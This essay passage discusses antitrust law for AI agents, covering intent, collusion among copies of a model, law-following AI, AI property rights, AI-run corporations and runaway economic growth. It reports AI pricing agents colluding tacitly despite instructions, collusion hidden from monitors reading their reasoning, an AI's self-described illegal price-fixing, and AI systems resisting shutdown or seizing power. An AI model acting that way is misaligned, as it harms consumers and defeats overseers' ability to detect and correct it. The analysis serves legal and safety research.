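Price manipulation and attempted monopolization both require specific intent, and nobody could have much confidence in an AI agent's sworn testimony about what it intended. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't a fatal problem, because courts usually infer people's intent from their actions and the circumstances. For an AI agent, a court could consider its instructions, its training, its behavior in tests and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. Legislators could also drop the intent requirement for AI agents and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

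That objective test would have made the silver case simpler. A reasonable person who owned much of the deliverable silver, and held contracts to buy more of it than everyone else owned, would have expected sellers to have trouble meeting those contracts. An agent that built the same position because silver looked cheap would also fail the test, even if it had never planned a squeeze.

Written reasoning is less reliable evidence. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a repeated game in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement, even when told not to collude. The researchers could also push the agents towards extreme collusion or fierce competition without leaving signs in the written reasoning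 that another AI model could detect.

An agent's reasoning can still be useful evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, called its own price-fixing illegal, which is the kind of statement prosecutors hope to find. But reasoning that looks innocent proves little, so a court would do better to rely on the owner's instructions and on tests of how the agent behaves.

### Can copies of one model conspire?

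Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements between separate parties, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary do not count as separate. Copperweld owned Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal manager founded a competitor, Copperweld sent his equipment supplier a warning letter. The supplier cancelled his order, and the new company opened nine months late. Copperweld also contacted banks that were considering lending to him. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and the award was about $7.5 million after tripling. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the two companies had "a complete unity of interest".

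Copies of an AI agent that all work for one company are in much the same position as Regal. They can agree on prices, purchases, or which supplier each will approach, and the law will treat their plan as the conduct of one firm. That conduct is unlawful under the Sherman Act only if it creates or threatens a monopoly. A company with 20% of a market could therefore have a thousand agents work together against a new competitor without violating either section, as long as it made no unlawful agreement with anyone outside the company. The Court left open what happens when one company owns only part of another, which matters for AI because of deals such as Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

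Competing firms that use copies of one model still have separate owners and separate profits. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), a case about how football teams license their intellectual property, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an arrangement deprives the market of "independent centers of decisionmaking". Under that test, these firms would very probably count as independent and therefore be legally capable of conspiring.

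It is hard to prove that copies of an AI agent working for different firms agreed to coordinate. If each copy sees only its own firm's information and they all reach the same price or buy the same chips, there may be no agreement, and parallel conduct is generally lawful. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses the closest real example, the cases against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged a **hub-and-spoke conspiracy**, in which competitors coordinate through a central company instead of talking to each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of the minds", which is hard to establish when each landlord has only handed its pricing to the same program.

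An AI developer looks like a hub if it pools its customers' private data or promises them that everyone's prices will rise. It looks much less like one if it only sells everyone the same model, though the customers' agents might still act alike because they had the same training.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* instead proposes requiring firms to certify an agent, by testing its behaviour in realistic markets, before letting it make market decisions. The best objection is that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and match them. The paper's reply is that the law tolerates this among people because they find it hard to sustain, and AI agents don't. That is persuasive for markets with a few sellers that use the same model, but weaker elsewhere, because in experiments such collusion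 tended to break down when the agents differed or there were more of them. Certifying every purchasing agent would also cost a lot, and a test of pricing wouldn't reveal a plan to buy up data centres.

### Agents designed to obey the law

O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to require that AI agents refuse illegal orders, at least in government and other high-stakes work. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their owner too much harm. They argue that suing the owner afterwards is a poor substitute because lawbreaking can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, and a company may have too little money to pay. They are most confident about the requirement for AI agents in government and less sure what the law should require of private companies.

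The alarm companies are the best historical evidence for the proposal that AI agents should follow the law, since law-following agents would have refused to divide up territories in 1906. Such agents would also have refused to join the price-fixing cartels in the vending machine simulations.

A law-following agent would have made much less difference to Standard Oil, since no federal law stopped the company from buying its rivals in 1872. Most of Microsoft's conduct falls between these cases, because the law applied but nobody knew exactly how. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that an agent in doubt might follow its prediction of what a court would decide. The reversals in the Microsoft case showed that even an honest, careful prediction could be wrong. An agent might instead avoid anything doubtful, but its owner would then lose business to competitors with bolder agents.

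O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this gap and list how to find and close loopholes quickly as an open question, because agents that can't break the law will have strong reasons to look for legal ways around it. Legislators might use the same agents to search for loopholes before anyone exploits them. That could help with narrow technical loopholes, but antitrust law deliberately leaves firms free to grow by offering a better product, and Congress is unlikely to change that.

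Agents may also help write the rules. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects advanced AI agents to produce law as well as be subject to it, since they can already draft statutes and interpret contracts. Theodore Vail sought a bargain in which AT&T would accept supervision in return for protection from competitors. An agent could lawfully draft a similar bargain for every state legislature at once and tailor each draft to local concerns.

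### Would property rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein address a different danger, that people and advanced AI systems will fight. Today a company can switch off or retrain an AI system that doesn't do what the company wants, which gives the system a reason to resist and the company a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. With these rights, AI systems could gain more from years of trade than from a fight. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has similarly argued that AI systems with lawful ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to seize power.

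Salib and Goldstein illustrate the bargain with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting would get each side 40% of the original resources on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

Peace could still leave people with little once the AI side has grown rich. If the AI side wins with probability w, it can expect 0.8w from a war and people can expect 0.8(1 − w). When w is 0.9, these shares are 72% and 8%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people would accept any settlement that left them more than 8%. Lawful purchases of compute, factories and energy could raise w without any hostile act.

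To limit the risk of growing AI power, the two authors would tie the rights to duties, such as a ban on AI systems investing in weapons or political influence, or improving their own abilities without human oversight. The AI systems might also have to record what they use compute for. These duties address force and politics, but an AI system could comply with all of them and still buy most of a region's data centres, so it would also have to be subject to antitrust rules.

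*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI's choice between trading and stealing. The AI gains more from theft than from trade, but it incurs a loss if people punish it. People punish theft only if punishing it would harm them less than doing nothing. When that holds, the AI expects punishment and trades instead.

Monopoly can upset the same comparison. A company that adds $5 to a million bills takes $5 million, yet no customer would spend more than $5 to fight it. Class actions and government agencies exist partly to solve this problem, but the cases suggest they are slow.

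Thompson also considers an AI that has no rivals and is too strong to punish. If it is patient, it will take only part of what people produce, because taking everything would leave nothing to take later. This gives people more reason to expect survival than prosperity. Suppose people would produce 100 units if they kept everything, and one unit less for each percentage point taken from them. The AI gets the most by taking half, in which case people produce 50 units and keep 25.

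The history of monopoly supports the claim that trade can replace violence. Standard Oil's owners had little reason to attack anyone because buying out competitors worked so well. But that history doesn't support the idea that peaceful trade keeps power evenly spread. Salib and Goldstein's main argument doesn't depend on that idea.

### Corporations run by AI

They and the law professor Yonathan Arbel have since proposed a legal form for such rights, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which would have human owners but AI managers. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so that anyone with legal authority could trace the action to the corporation and its owners. Businesses would have to check the certificate before dealing with an AI agent.

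The proposal relies more on incentives than on obedience. An A-corp that harms someone loses money it could have spent on its goals, so its managers have a reason to take care. They also have a reason to give authority only to AI systems that share those goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and compute, and over time the remaining ones should behave like coherent agents that respond to the law.

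The registry would be very useful against hidden accumulation, because a regulator could add up the holdings of every A-corp with the same owner. Under *Copperweld*, wholly owned A-corps would count as one enterprise. The selection argument has a weakness, because competition removes badly run companies but also favours companies that have found a way to charge more than their competitors can. Standard Oil survived for both reasons. Damages deter a monopolist poorly if they are paid after twenty years of extra profit, especially if the owners have already withdrawn the money.

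Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that A-corps could create an AI oligarchy. They answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical sectors or allow them to grow only if they had a good record. A limit on growth would be the most relevant safeguard here because, like the silver exchanges' limits, it could apply before anyone proved a violation. It would work only if the government set it while A-corps were still too small to lobby effectively against it.

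### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's main concern is a country that becomes dominant through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Economies have usually grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, which keeps the ratio between two equally fast-growing countries the same. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, he argues, output could pay for more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would speed up. In his model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years,

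Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k sets the pace. With k at 0.01, a country that starts with 2 units and a country that starts with 1 reach 10 and 1.7 after 40 years. After 49 years they reach 100 and 2.

Trade complicates this, because smaller countries can trade with each other and grow as a bloc. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise its share above half. He is more convinced by the objection that countries that are behind can copy what the leader invents. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

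The business cases support that objection. Rival telephone companies multiplied once Bell's patents expired, and makers of compatible PCs took over the market that IBM had opened. Companies sell new technology because it is profitable, and an American AI company would have the same reason to sell abroad. Export controls on AI chips show that governments can at least partly restrict this trade. If a country did pull ahead, antitrust law would offer little help, since no court has authority over the whole world economy. Even De Beers, a single company, stayed beyond the reach of American courts for decades.

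A single company would find it harder. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital could pass the rest of the world in nine months if its capital doubled every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. He would bet against such fast growth soon after AI can do nearly all work, when he expects doubling to take about a year. Nine doublings would then take about nine years, which gives competitors time to catch up. In a later note he called the scenario more plausible if the starting point is after a period of very rapid improvement in AI software.

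Forethought published the essay as speculation, and no company has ever grown this way. But Davidson's argument reveals an assumption behind the more hopeful cases. Newcomers weakened Standard Oil and De Beers because they could grow at least as fast as the leader. If a bigger company also grows faster, waiting for competitors to weaken it no longer works.

Hadshar worries more broadly that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions, through some mixture of seized power, extreme wealth and control over what others know. Governments now depend on taxes from people's work. If most of their revenue came from a few AI companies instead, they would have less reason to serve voters. She adds that this might not happen, because AI may improve more slowly than expected, competition may keep good models widely available, and people who have power today will fight to keep it.

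No company now earns even 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, so controlling one chokepoint falls far short of the outcome Hadshar fears. Most of the monopolists in the table faced governments, newspapers and courts that they did not control. Bell came closest to an exception, because the Defense Department lobbied against breaking it up. In Hadshar's fictional scenario for the 2030s, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. The economic models that forecast harm from blocking it run on one company's technology, and voters who ask their AI assistants about the merger get answers from models made by the same two companies.
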